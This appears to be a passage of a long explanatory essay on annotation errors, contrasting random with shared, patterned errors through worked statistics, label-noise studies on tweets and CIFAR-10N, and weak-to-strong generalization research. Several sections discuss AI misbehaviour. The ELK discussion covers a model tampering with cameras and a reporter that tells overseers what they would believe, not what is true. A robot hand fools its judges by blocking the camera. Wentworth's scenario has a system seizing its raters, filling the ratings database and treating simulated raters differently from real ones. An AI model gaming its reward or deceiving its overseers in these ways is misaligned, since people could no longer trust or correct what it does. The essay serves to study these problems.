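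Plank also considers separating errors from variation an important and largely neglected problem. Records of who gave each label help, which is one reason she urges researchers to publish them. Someone who clicks at random will be inconsistent across the whole set, while the people who objected to the joke will probably object to similar jokes. This comparison needs many labels from each person, and it can't identify a careless annotator who follows a simple habit, such as marking everything acceptable.

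The other common objection is that a deployed system must often give one answer. The website has to show the joke or hide it, and if it always follows the larger share of annotators, a perfect soft label leads to the same decision as a majority vote. But the owners need not use 50% as the cut-off. They could hide a comment whenever

*q* × (harm of showing it to someone who objects) > (1 − *q*) × (harm of hiding it from someone who does not)

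where *q* is the predicted share of people who object. With *q* at 0.3, they should hide the joke if the first harm is more than 2.3 times the second. A model trained only on majority labels may give the joke almost no chance of being unacceptable, so its output would not support this calculation.

A system can also abstain when people's labels are uncertain, as Zhang and Evans suggest for image classifiers. A website could send comments with uncertain labels to a moderator, but the moderator would still need a rule for whose objections count. Soft labels and juries can inform that choice, but neither determines how much weight to give the 24 objectors from the group against the 70 people who saw no insult.

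## The view that shared errors cannot be seen in the labels

Cleaning, averaging and soft labels all rely on the labels that annotators gave. If most annotators make the same mistake about one kind of example, their labels may be indistinguishable from correct ones. Sceptics argue that no calculation on the labels can then show whether the annotators were right. Their argument does not establish how often annotators share mistakes in practice.

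### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose that 60 of the website's 1,000 comments are sarcastic, and that the three annotators chose "unacceptable" in 171 of their 180 judgments of these comments, or 95%. If the sarcasm is hostile, the annotators recognized the insults and made nine mistakes. If it is friendly, they mistook jokes for abuse and only the other nine judgments are right.

A detector will flag the nine labels because they don't fit the others. Reversing them corrects nine errors if the sarcasm is hostile, but removes the only correct labels these comments have if it is friendly. The detector has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same output, which must be wrong in one of them. A larger network or a more elaborate voting rule has the same problem.

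The difficulty also shows in the equation for the observed labels:

*q* = *p* × (1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*) × *a*

Here *q* is the share of judgments that are "unacceptable", *p* is the share of sarcastic comments that are truly unacceptable, *u* is the chance that an annotator labels an unacceptable comment acceptable, and *a* is the chance that an annotator labels an acceptable comment unacceptable. Only *q* can be estimated from the labels, and it is 0.95. That value fits if all the sarcasm is hostile (*p* = 1, *u* = 0.05), if it is all friendly (*p* = 0, *a* = 0.95), or if it is a mixture (for example, *p* = 0.5, *u* = 0, *a* = 0.9). More labels would make the estimate of *q* more precise, but there would still be one equation with three unknowns.

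Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, leads to the same conclusion. It multiplies the odds of one explanation against another by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first to its probability under the second. These labels are equally probable under both explanations, so the ratio is 1. Someone who first thought the sarcasm was three times as likely to be hostile as friendly should still think so after a million more labels of the same kind.

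### Information that settles the question

If the owners know the annotators' error rates, they can solve the equation for *p*:

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *u*)

For the borderline comments in the earlier example, the formula recovers the true 55% from the observed 44.6%. But the owners need the error rates for sarcastic comments, and the average rates for all comments may be very different. Even the right rates may not help. If annotators condemn 95% of sarcastic comments whatever the writer meant, their labels contain no information about which ones are friendly. In that case *a* is 0.95 and *u* is 0.05, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

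A trusted set gives more direct evidence. If a senior moderator rereads 50 comments chosen at random, she will see three sarcastic ones on average, with only about a 4% chance of seeing none. Even a few should show whether the annotators have been misreading jokes. But if only five of the 1,000 comments were of the kind the annotators misread, a random sample of 50 would miss all five 77% of the time. The check also fails if the moderator misreads the jokes as the annotators did, because her labels will then match theirs.

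The owners can also learn the truth from several labels per comment if the annotators' errors are independent among comments with the same true label. Annotators then agree more often than they would by chance only because they are responding to the same truth, so the owners can work out the annotators' accuracy from how often they agree.

Suppose that half of a set of comments are unacceptable and that each annotator is equally accurate on both kinds. Let *c* be twice an annotator's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. For annotators 1 and 2,

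2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = *c*₁ × *c*₂

and the same holds for the other pairs. If annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comments, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then

*c*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so *c*₁ is 0.8 and annotator 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for annotator 2 and 70% for annotator 3, all without a single true label. Two annotators would not be enough, since one rate of agreement can't determine two accuracies.

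Even here the owners have to assume that their annotators do better than chance, which they cannot establish from the labels alone. The square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8, and annotators who were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as annotators who were right at those rates.

### Three annotators with one bias

The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's accuracy from the labels, assumes that annotators make errors independently. A shared bias can make it fail completely. Suppose the sarcasm is friendly, so that the 1,000 comments consist of 200 real insults, 740 plainly acceptable remarks and 60 harmless jokes. Each annotator labels the insults and plain remarks correctly 95% of the time, but marks 95% of the jokes as unacceptable.

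The jokes then receive the same pattern of labels as the insults. Given enough comments like these, the method concludes that 26% are unacceptable and that every annotator is 95% accurate. This fits the labels perfectly, but the true figures are 20% and 89.6%. All three annotators will condemn about 51 of the 60 jokes, and for each of these the method puts the probability that the comment is unacceptable at

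0.26 × 0.95³ / (0.26 × 0.95³ + 0.74 × 0.05³) = 0.9996

If one of the three recognizes the joke, the probability is still 87%. Adding more annotators with the same bias only raises that probability.

Adding a more accurate annotator doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a fourth annotator labels every comment correctly. She labels only 200 of the 260 comments that the method classifies as unacceptable as such, so it estimates her accuracy on unacceptable comments at 77%, well below the 95% it estimates for the three who misread the jokes. When she disagrees with all three about a joke, the method still assigns a 99.8% probability to their label.

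A shared bias can sometimes be detected from the labels. If annotators condemned the jokes only 70% of the time, the jokes would get more mixed labels than the insults or the plain remarks. With ten labels for each comment, a statistician could probably tell that the set contained a third kind of comment. The labels still wouldn't show whether those comments were acceptable.

### Why robust methods need a sound majority

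Robust statistics, the study of estimates that withstand bad data, has a similar limit. Suppose 101 annotators score a reply from 1 to 7 and one types 700 by mistake. The mean rises by nearly 7 points, but the median, the middle score, hardly moves. The median stays within the range of the correct scores if up to 50 scores are wrong, however extreme they are, but 51 wrong scores can move it anywhere.

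A better formula cannot remove this limit in general. If half the annotators score a reply 2 and half score it 6, the scores alone don't show which half was careful. A method can identify both candidate scores, but choosing between them requires outside information.

Scattered errors are an exception, because the correct label can then be the most common one even when most labels are wrong, as with the noisy digits. However, the correct label has to be the most common for every kind of example. In the friendly-sarcasm case, almost 90% of the judgments are right, but the wrong label is the most common on nearly every joke.

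### Human preferences and human mistakes

A moderator can check a comment against a website's written rules. There are no written rules for what people want, so a system that learns human preferences must infer them from people's choices and ratings, which also reflect their mistakes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this could be fatal. In point 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, he describes annotators' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". He argues that the best predictor of their answers will therefore predict their errors too, and that a system that learned the answers perfectly would have a false description of what people want. A more capable learner would not avoid this, because the errors are in the answers themselves. Yudkowsky adds that a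 system that perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the people who give them.

Yudkowsky next contrasts preferences with factual beliefs. A system with false beliefs about the world makes wrong predictions, and training can correct it. But if a system has learned a goal that matches the ratings in training and differs from human wishes elsewhere, nothing comparable exposes the difference.

When most annotators share an error, the reasoning in the sarcasm example also implies that a learner will reproduce it. Concluding that maximizing the ratings would be fatal requires further premises about how wrong the ratings can be and how strongly a system will optimize for them.

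Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has shown why bias is harder to deal with than noise. His example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgment. In one experiment, researchers asked American students whether they would buy a product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked how much they would pay. The digits strongly affected the answers.

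Armstrong imagines a shopper who values a keyboard at $25, with random variation of about $5. After thinking about a number *s*, the shopper offers on average

¾ × $25 + ¼ × *s*

If *s* averages 50, the average offer is $31.25. After seeing enough offers, an observer can reject the theory that the shopper values the keyboard at $25 and errs only at random, since random errors would average out. But she can't tell from the offers whether the shopper values the keyboard at $25 and has an anchoring bias, or has no bias and really wants the keyboard more after seeing a higher number. Both theories predict the same offers, and neither is much simpler than the other.

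Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general result. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour π, where

*p*(*R*) = π

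Any reward function can satisfy this equation, because there is always a planner that ignores *R* and produces π. We therefore cannot infer what the person wants from behaviour alone. Whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour and under which the machine's loss is at least half the maximum possible.

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function, and they find that it doesn't help. Three absurd accounts are about as short as any account can be:

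- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always chooses the worst option.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which we can work out from any correct account. A realistic account would probably also have to explain, for example, why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

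Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic account from its opposite. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

Someone who gives to charity but sometimes forgets may want to help and have a poor memory, or may want to do harm and nearly always do the opposite of what would achieve it. Both descriptions fit the behaviour, and the second is only slightly longer because it adds two minus signs, one to the person's goal and one to how they act on it. The same difficulty arises with the annotators who might have been wrong 90% of the time.

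The theorem assumes that the observer already knows everything the person would do, so watching for longer can't resolve the ambiguity. It also assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with qualitative arguments.

Mindermann and Armstrong hope that preferences can still be learned from enough data and a few assumptions that people share, which they call normative assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Like the assumption that annotators do better than chance, these assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the observations.

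### Predicting the annotator instead of the truth

A model may contain information that its annotators lack and still learn to repeat their mistakes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program then searches for actions that lead to footage people like. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks good whatever happens. The model may contain the information that the cameras are unreliable, and the problem is how to extract it.

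One approach is to train a second model, called a reporter, to answer questions about what the first model has inferred. People watch footage of simple situations and answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, and the reporter trains on their answers. It might become a direct translator, which reports what the first model's internal state implies about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. If people answered every training question correctly, both would give the same answers to those questions, so no amount of such data could distinguish them.

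Mistakes in the training answers make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose that tampering fooled people in 10 of 1,000 examples. A perfect human simulator would match all 1,000 recorded answers, while a perfect direct translator would match only 990. A detector that compared the recorded answers with the simulator's would find none of the 10 errors.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, later offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* discusses one suggestion, to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the first model's internal state. A human simulator should depend less on that state, because it uses only what people can see. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage. Its answers would vary more without being more truthful.

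In 2017 Dario Amodei and colleagues described a simpler case, in which a robot hand trained on human judgments of its performance learned to place itself between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. Because the judges rewarded a movement that looked right from one angle, the hand could learn it without a model of what they believed.

### The objection from massive label noise

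In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), the optimist Simplicia argues that biased human ratings might do little harm if networks can learn from data in which most labels are wrong. She cites experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, in which networks learned to read digits from 20 noisy labels for every correct one, and asks why biased ratings shouldn't likewise cause a small loss of performance instead of death. She also finds the opposing philosophical argument plausible, and suggests that each result may hold for a different kind of system. The conversation is interrupted before the pessimist, Doomimir, answers her.

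In the online discussion that followed, critics replied that the correct label in the experiments with biased noise was always at least as common as any wrong one. Accuracy fell from almost 90% to about 50% when the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one. This suggests that a network would learn the wrong answer in the cases that point 20 concerns, where annotators usually choose wrongly.

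A defender of the objection answered that if predictable errors were so harmful, accuracy should have fallen steadily as they became more common, and it had not. The critics replied that these tests count only the network's most probable answer, so they don't show the errors' growing effect on its probabilities. Accuracy drops suddenly when a wrong label becomes the most common one for a digit, because the network then gets nearly every picture of that digit wrong.

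Simplicia's conclusion can still be right when the shared mistakes affect few examples. A model that copies the annotators' view of friendly sarcasm will mislabel 60 comments in 1,000 and can label the rest correctly. The owners of a comment filter might reasonably accept that. The harm could be much greater if a system searched for whatever its annotators would rate most highly.

### Small errors everywhere or large errors in some places

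*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023) is a written conversation in which Eli Tyre questions the AI safety researcher John Wentworth about point 20. Tyre accepts that a model trained on biased ratings will be wrong in places and that some value will be lost there, but he asks why a model that is "a little off, in a predictable direction" should be catastrophic.

Wentworth replies that it needn't be, if it is only a little off everywhere. He thinks the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests the data are roughly right, when human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations.

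Simple arithmetic supports the distinction. Let *v* be the true value of an option and *r* its rating, and suppose that no rating is wrong by more than *C*. If *x* is the option with the highest rating and *z* is the best option, then

*v*(*x*) ≥ *r*(*x*) − *C* ≥ *r*(*z*) − *C* ≥ *v*(*z*) − 2*C*

so picking the highest rating never costs more than 2*C*. On a scale of 100 points, ratings that are always within 2 points of the truth lead to a choice within 4 points of the best.

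Now suppose that 99% of ratings are exactly right, but that 1% of options are worthless and get the highest rating. Someone who picks an option at random will get a worthless one 1% of the time. Someone who picks the highest rated of 100 random options will get one 63% of the time, and with 500 options, over 99% of the time. The ratings are more accurate on average than before, but searching through more options makes it more likely that the one picked is worthless.

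Wentworth gives everyday examples of ratings that miss what people want. A visitor to a theme park may spend 95% of the day in queues, but the queues make up only 30% of the memory. People also misjudge how much a long commute will affect their happiness. He expects a system that mildly optimized such ratings to produce lives that look good but don't feel good, though he says this alone need not cause extinction.

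In describing the worst outcomes, he assumes that a powerful system has come to pursue high ratings for their own sake. It might lock its raters into mechanical suits that press the approval button, or fill the ratings database with approvals. He argues that training would favour this goal over human happiness because pursuing ratings would earn more reward whenever the two goals differed.

One of Tyre's objections is that, with a trillion examples of happy situations, a system might learn a concept of happiness that was right in every respect people care about, even if it was vague in borderline cases. Wentworth agrees that a system would probably learn such a concept, and that things might turn out well if the system then pursued it. But he doubts whether training on ratings would give it that goal.

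Tyre also points out that annotators would heavily penalize any attempt to seize control of them in a simulation. Wentworth answers that a system with an accurate model of its training could tell simulated people from the real ones who supply its ratings, and treat them differently. Tyre suggests that a system might learn simple aversions, such as to hurting people, long before it understood how its ratings were produced. He concludes that the argument is a good guess, though he expects advanced systems to be strange in ways nobody has predicted.

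Their disagreement is therefore mostly about what training produces, which the identification argument doesn't settle. Wentworth himself notes that training on labelled examples of happy people could turn out well even if point 20 is true. Point 20 covers only what would happen if a system optimized hard for the labels.

A commenter on the conversation disputes even the claim that hard optimization must fail. Suppose a rating is the sum of an option's true value and an independent error. If extremely high values are much more common than extremely large errors, the options with the highest ratings will mostly have very high value, and selecting more strictly keeps improving the result. Another commenter objects that real errors are not independent of value. The errors are clearly not independent in the example of the worthless options with top ratings.

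Davis later defended the optimistic side with evidence from language models. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that a reward model would score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. As they weakened the penalty, the scores kept rising, but human readers liked the summaries more at first and then less. Some of the over-optimized summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Pursuing a flawed score worked up to a point, and developers could use the penalty to stop near it. They could find that point because readers could see that the later summaries were bad. If the readers had shared the reward model's mistakes, they would have kept liking the summaries more as the scores rose.

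Tyre and Wentworth also considered raters who knew everything. Such raters would make no mistakes, so training would no longer favour a system that wanted high ratings over one that wanted happy people. The two systems would behave identically throughout training, but Wentworth thinks they could still behave differently afterwards.

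## Are annotators' errors random or patterned?

People who trust averaging and people who distrust labels mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether annotators' errors are random or patterned. Suppose 30% of the labels in a large set of comments are wrong. If the errors are random, a large model can average them out and become almost perfect. If annotators always mislabel the same 30% of comments, a model that copies them will label only 70% correctly.

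Many real cases probably lie between these two. Annotators might mislabel 40% of sarcastic comments and 5% of the rest. These errors are patterned, but averaging still works because most annotators label each kind of comment correctly. To settle the dispute, researchers need to know both whether errors follow a pattern and how often that pattern leads most annotators to choose the wrong label.

Random and patterned errors can have the same error rate, so the most useful experiments keep the number of errors fixed and change which examples are mislabelled.

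### Human-originated errors in tweets

Chong and colleagues, whose detector ranks labels by a pretrained model's loss, also ran an experiment of this kind. They used TweetNLP, a set of 1,827 tweets in which each of 26,435 words and symbols has a label for its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Seventeen experts had produced the original labels, which served as the truth. Other researchers had later collected labels for the same tweets from non-experts. Chong and colleagues added errors to the experts' labels in four ways. Two were uniform noise and class-dependent noise. The other two, which they call human-originated noise, drew on the non-experts' labels:

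- Dissenting label: choose words where at least one non-expert disagreed with the final label, and substitute one of the dissenting labels.
- Dissenting worker: choose one non-expert and use that person's label wherever it differs from the final one, then repeat with other people until enough labels have changed.

A fifth version used the non-experts' majority vote, the same labels that lowered accuracy most in Chong and colleagues' training tests. In *Working with Label Errors in NLP*, their summary of the research, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) give an example of human error in which two annotators confused the noun "advice" with the verb "advise". A random replacement might have labelled the word an adjective, a mistake few people would make.

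The researchers trained DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, on each version, in which between 0% and 17.5% of the labels were wrong. They put errors in the test labels as well as the training labels, because real test sets contain errors too. Each model therefore had two error rates. The measured error is how often the model disagrees with the noisy test labels, and the true error is how often it disagrees with the experts.

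With uniform or class-dependent noise, the true error stayed low even when 17.5% of the labels were wrong. With human-originated noise, the true error was higher but the measured error was lower, so test scores improved as the models got worse.

If 175 of 1,000 test words have wrong labels, a model might still label the other 825 correctly. On each of the 175, it is marked wrong if it gives the correct label and right if it repeats the annotators' error.

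| Wrong labels copied | True error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 175 | 0% | 17.5% |
| 70 of 175 | 7% | 10.5% |
| 105 of 175 | 10.5% | 7% |
| 175 of 175 | 17.5% | 0% |

The measured error understates the true error only if the model copies more of the wrong labels than it corrects. Mistakes on the other 825 words raise both error rates equally, so they don't affect this comparison. In most of the tests by Chong and colleagues, the measured error was too high, so the models must have corrected more wrong labels than they copied. The exception was the majority vote at higher noise levels, where they must have copied more than they corrected. The damage there grew roughly in proportion to the number of wrong labels, and buying more labels of the same kind would not have stopped it.

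These results come from one small dataset, and two of the methods made a pattern likely from the start because they drew errors only from words that somebody had disagreed on. The majority vote is better evidence because it contains the errors that a group of annotators made together. Even so, untrained people probably don't know all the conventions that linguists use to classify words, and would probably break an unfamiliar convention the same way each time.

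Chong and colleagues also checked whether their human-originated errors resemble ordinary ones by comparing them with errors that people had confirmed in film reviews. A trained model had distinctively high losses on uniform and class-dependent errors. Its losses on the confirmed errors, like those on the human-originated errors, were lower and more spread out, and many overlapped with its losses on correct labels.

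### Human labels for 50,000 photographs

In a larger study, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used photographs that almost anyone can recognize. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, with three people labelling each picture. The pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and the base rate was three cents for every ten. The relabelled set, CIFAR-10N, is the one on which a simple classifier did well in the research on averaging. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, judged by CIFAR-10's official labels.

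To test for a pattern, Wei and colleagues divided the pictures of each class into five groups of similar images and counted how often annotators mistook the pictures in each group for each of the other classes. If errors depended only on the true class, all five groups of deer, for example, would have the same error rates apart from chance. The rates differed far too much for chance to explain (*p* ≈ 10⁻³⁶), and annotators made more mistakes on some kinds of deer than on others.

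The researchers then measured what the pattern costs. They created artificial labels with the same confusions between classes as the human ones, so that a truck became a car equally often in both versions, but which trucks became cars was random. The same network, trained in the ordinary way, gave these results:

| Labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with artificial errors |
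|---|---|---|---|
| Official labels | 0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Majority of three annotators | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One annotator per picture | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any of the three gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

In the majority labels, artificial errors lowered the network's accuracy by less than one point, while the same number of human errors lowered it by five. The network also memorized wrong human labels more readily than artificial ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to annotators making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous pictures, where the wrong label is easier to learn.

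Some methods worked well despite the pattern. DivideMix, which discards labels that look suspicious and treats those pictures as unlabelled, reached 92.6% accuracy on the worst labels, within 0.3 points of its result with artificial errors. ELR did slightly better with human errors than with artificial ones on all five versions of the CIFAR-10 labels. But a correction based on the error rates between classes, which can't account for differences within a class, reached only 79.8% on the worst labels, 7.1 points below its result with artificial errors.

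In the published figures, all three annotators gave the same label to 60.27% of the pictures and the correct label to 59.79%. The difference, 0.48%, is about 240 pictures to which all three gave the same wrong label. If the annotators had erred independently and chosen among the nine wrong classes at random, they would have done this for only three or four pictures, and the majority vote would have been wrong about 6% of the time instead of the actual 9%.

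So the annotators' errors were patterned, coinciding much more often than random errors would, but unanimous errors were still rare. Some of the 240 may be mistakes in the official labels. A larger group of annotators would probably have chosen the correct label for most of the other disputed photographs. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the correct label was the most likely choice on at least 96% of images, even in the worst set.

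Results for a companion set with 100 classes, CIFAR-100N, were less clear. About 40% of the labels were wrong, but human errors reduced the accuracy of ordinary training by only 1.2 points more than artificial ones did, and several methods did slightly better with the human errors. This may be because the confusions between classes already account for most of the pattern. For example, annotators mistook about a fifth of the snakes and worms for each other, and the artificial labels reproduced that. The annotators' most common label for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong. Averaging can't correct that, and the artificial labels had the same fault.

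### Small models as teachers

Both of these studies tested fairly small learners on human errors. Research on much larger learners has mostly used errors made by other models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a substitute for that problem, they studied a small model teaching a large one.

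The method has three steps. The researchers train the small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They train the large model on those labels. They also train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three results:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

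The student is the large model trained on the teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. In one experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was 56.6% accurate. A stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. Dividing the student's 7.6-point gain over AlexNet by the ceiling's 18.3-point gain gives a PGR of 0.42. The PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its teacher, and 1 if it lost no accuracy from the teacher's mistakes.

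Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none of it with the weakest teachers. Students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people had preferred, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

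Burns and colleagues suggest that a student model can surpass its teacher because it already learned much about the task in earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which task to perform. If so, a few thousand flawed labels may be enough.

The students copied some of their teacher's errors. We can tell because a student that was always right would agree with its teacher only as often as the teacher was right, and these students agreed more often than that. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though training rewarded agreement and the larger students had more capacity to learn the mistakes. This supports the view that large models cope well with wrong labels, at least when the errors come from a smaller model.

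Other results from the same research support the sceptics. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the examples. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language questions and 5 on the preference data, but developers can't identify the peak without correct labels. Burns and colleagues also point out that a student fitted to unlimited labels from one teacher should end up copying it exactly, with a PGR of zero. When errors are random, more labels bring a learner closer to the truth.

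A model trained on wrong labels can still contain useful information about the right ones. On a selection of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple linear classifier on the student's internal representations. The classifier was 72% accurate with the original model and 78% accurate after the model had trained on the teacher's flawed labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. They compare this to research on spurious cues, which are features that correlate with a label in the training data but have no real connection to it. Models trained on such data can give badly biased answers while still representing the right concept. Dataset owners with a set of trusted labels might therefore be able to recover the concept.

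### The same error rate with different errors

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of error matters. They used a mid-sized GPT-4-family model's internal representation of some science questions, which is a long list of numbers for each question. The teacher was a linear classifier that used only the numbers at the start of each list, and the student was a linear classifier that used more of them. The student could therefore reproduce all of its teacher's mistakes, and it was hardly more accurate than the teacher.

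They then replaced the teacher's labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to make the same share wrong. The student was now much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the teacher's labels. The student's accuracy was close to that of the teacher's original labels, so it had filtered out the random errors but kept the patterned ones.

Next, they varied which questions in the language tasks had wrong labels, again keeping the number of errors the same. They tested five versions, with the errors placed on random questions, the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions where a model trained on correct labels was least confident, or those where it was most confidently right. The PGR varied widely between these versions. When the errors fell on the longest questions, the student quickly learned the rule and began to reproduce it.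 When they were random, it often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating the small model's answer, followed by a request for the student's own opinion. The student could then match every training label by repeating the answer in the question. They ran this test with both ordinary training and a method called the confidence loss, which replaces the small model's label as the training target with a mixture of that label and the student's own most probable answer. Training therefore pushes the student less strongly toward labels it would otherwise reject.

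| Training method | PGR, original questions | PGR, teacher's answer in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

Almost all the benefit disappeared even with the confidence loss, although that loss still helped on several tasks. The teacher's accuracy was the same in both columns, but the student could predict the teacher's answers, right or wrong, more easily in one than in the other.

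None of these teachers was a person. A small model's mistakes come from its limited capacity, and a larger model may have trouble imitating them because its training data rarely included anything like them. Human mistakes are different because language models train on enormous amounts of human writing and become good at predicting what people will say, including their errors. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic about human supervision. They also note that the models had probably been trained on similar questions, a problem the AlexNet experiment avoids because its students had not previously been trained on any labels.

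### When a student can outdo its teacher

Later theory explains these results in more detail. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, improve on an inequality from earlier research that links the student's gain to its disagreement with the teacher:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε

The misfit is the average distance between the student's answers and the teacher's, and ε is a remainder that the paper calculates.

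Suppose an essay deserves a score of 5, and two teachers trained on different samples give it 4 and 8. Their average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A student that learns the average of their scores, 6, has a squared error of 1. Its squared distance from each teacher is 4, so the misfit is 4. The remainder is zero in this case, so the student's error is lower than the teachers' average error by exactly the misfit (5 − 1 = 4). The student still has an error of 1 because the teachers' scores are 1 point too high on average. If both teachers had given the essay an 8, the student would have learned 8 and would not have improved on them.

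Disagreement alone is no advantage. A student that gave the essay a 9 would have a misfit of 13 and a squared error of 16. For squared errors the remainder is

ε = 2 × √(student's squared error) × √(squared distance from the average teacher)

with both squared quantities averaged over examples. Here it is 2 × 4 × 3 = 24, and 5 − 13 + 24 = 16. The student benefits from disagreeing only if it moves towards what its possible teachers would say on average. A real student usually has just one teacher, so the average is over all the teachers that could have produced that student.

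Xu and colleagues also work out a simplified case that shows how more labels can hurt. The teacher is a linear model with *d* adjustable numbers, and a very large student learns from *n* of its labels, where *n* is less than *d*. The gain approaches

*B* × (1 − *n*/*d*)

where *B* measures how much such teachers vary by chance. If *n* is half of *d*, the gain is half of *B*. As *n* approaches *d* the gain shrinks to nothing, because *d* labels are enough to work out a linear teacher completely, mistakes included.

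In experiments with language models, averaging the labels of several teachers lowered the student's loss, mainly by reducing chance variation. But most of the loss was bias, the error that remains after averaging. Larger students had less bias, which averaging over teachers cannot explain. Xu and colleagues accept that a fuller explanation would need to cover what students learn before they see the teacher's labels.

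They also tried giving the student a different training penalty on examples where the teacher was unsure. When a small Qwen model taught a much larger one to predict people's preferences between responses, the change raised the student's accuracy from 66.0% to 69.2%. The method can identify only mistakes that the teacher has doubts about, and annotators who all misread the same sarcastic comment may have no doubts about their labels.

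*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) examines the role of regularization, a training penalty that keeps a model simple. A teacher with too little regularization fits random noise in its training data, and a student with suitable regularization can smooth out the resulting errors. A teacher with too much oversimplifies. The paper proves that if both models use the same standard form of regression, the student can never outperform a teacher whose penalty is at or above the best level. At that point, the teacher's remaining errors include systematic ones that further smoothing can't remove.

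The student needs some other advantage to outperform the teacher, and Moniri and Hassani describe two. The student's regularization may suit the task better than the teacher's, or the student may have learned something beforehand that the teacher can't learn at all. In the second case, the student can learn the easy part of the task from the teacher's labels and keep its own knowledge of the hard part.

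A student can also learn the hard part from the flawed labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse examples that contain an easy feature, a hard one or both. In pictures of dogs, for instance, the face might be the easy feature and the tail the hard one. Their teacher can't use tails, so it does no better than guessing when a picture shows only a tail. But it correctly labels pictures that show both, and a student with a more flexible network can learn what tails look like from these. The student can then classify the tail-only pictures correctly, even though many of them were labelled wrongly.

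Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, such a student can reach almost perfect accuracy while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. But in their experiments, training the student until it fitted every label raised its error back to nearly the teacher's level. This matches the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed. The early success depends on having enough pictures with both features and on the teacher guessing about tails. If the teacher had consistently labelled tail-only pictures "cat", the student would have had a simple rule to learn.

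### An experiment with human teachers

The tweets and photographs are the only evidence here about the mistakes people make, and both show a clear pattern. Annotators shared mistakes more often on the tweets, where the majority label was wrong for a fifth of the words, than on the photographs, where it was wrong for 9%. Expertise is a likely reason, since most people can recognize a frog but few know how linguists would classify every word in a tweet. On this evidence, averaging labels should work well when annotators understand the task but find some examples hard to see or read, and badly when they lack knowledge that the task requires, because people with the same gap in their knowledge tend to make the same wrong guesses.

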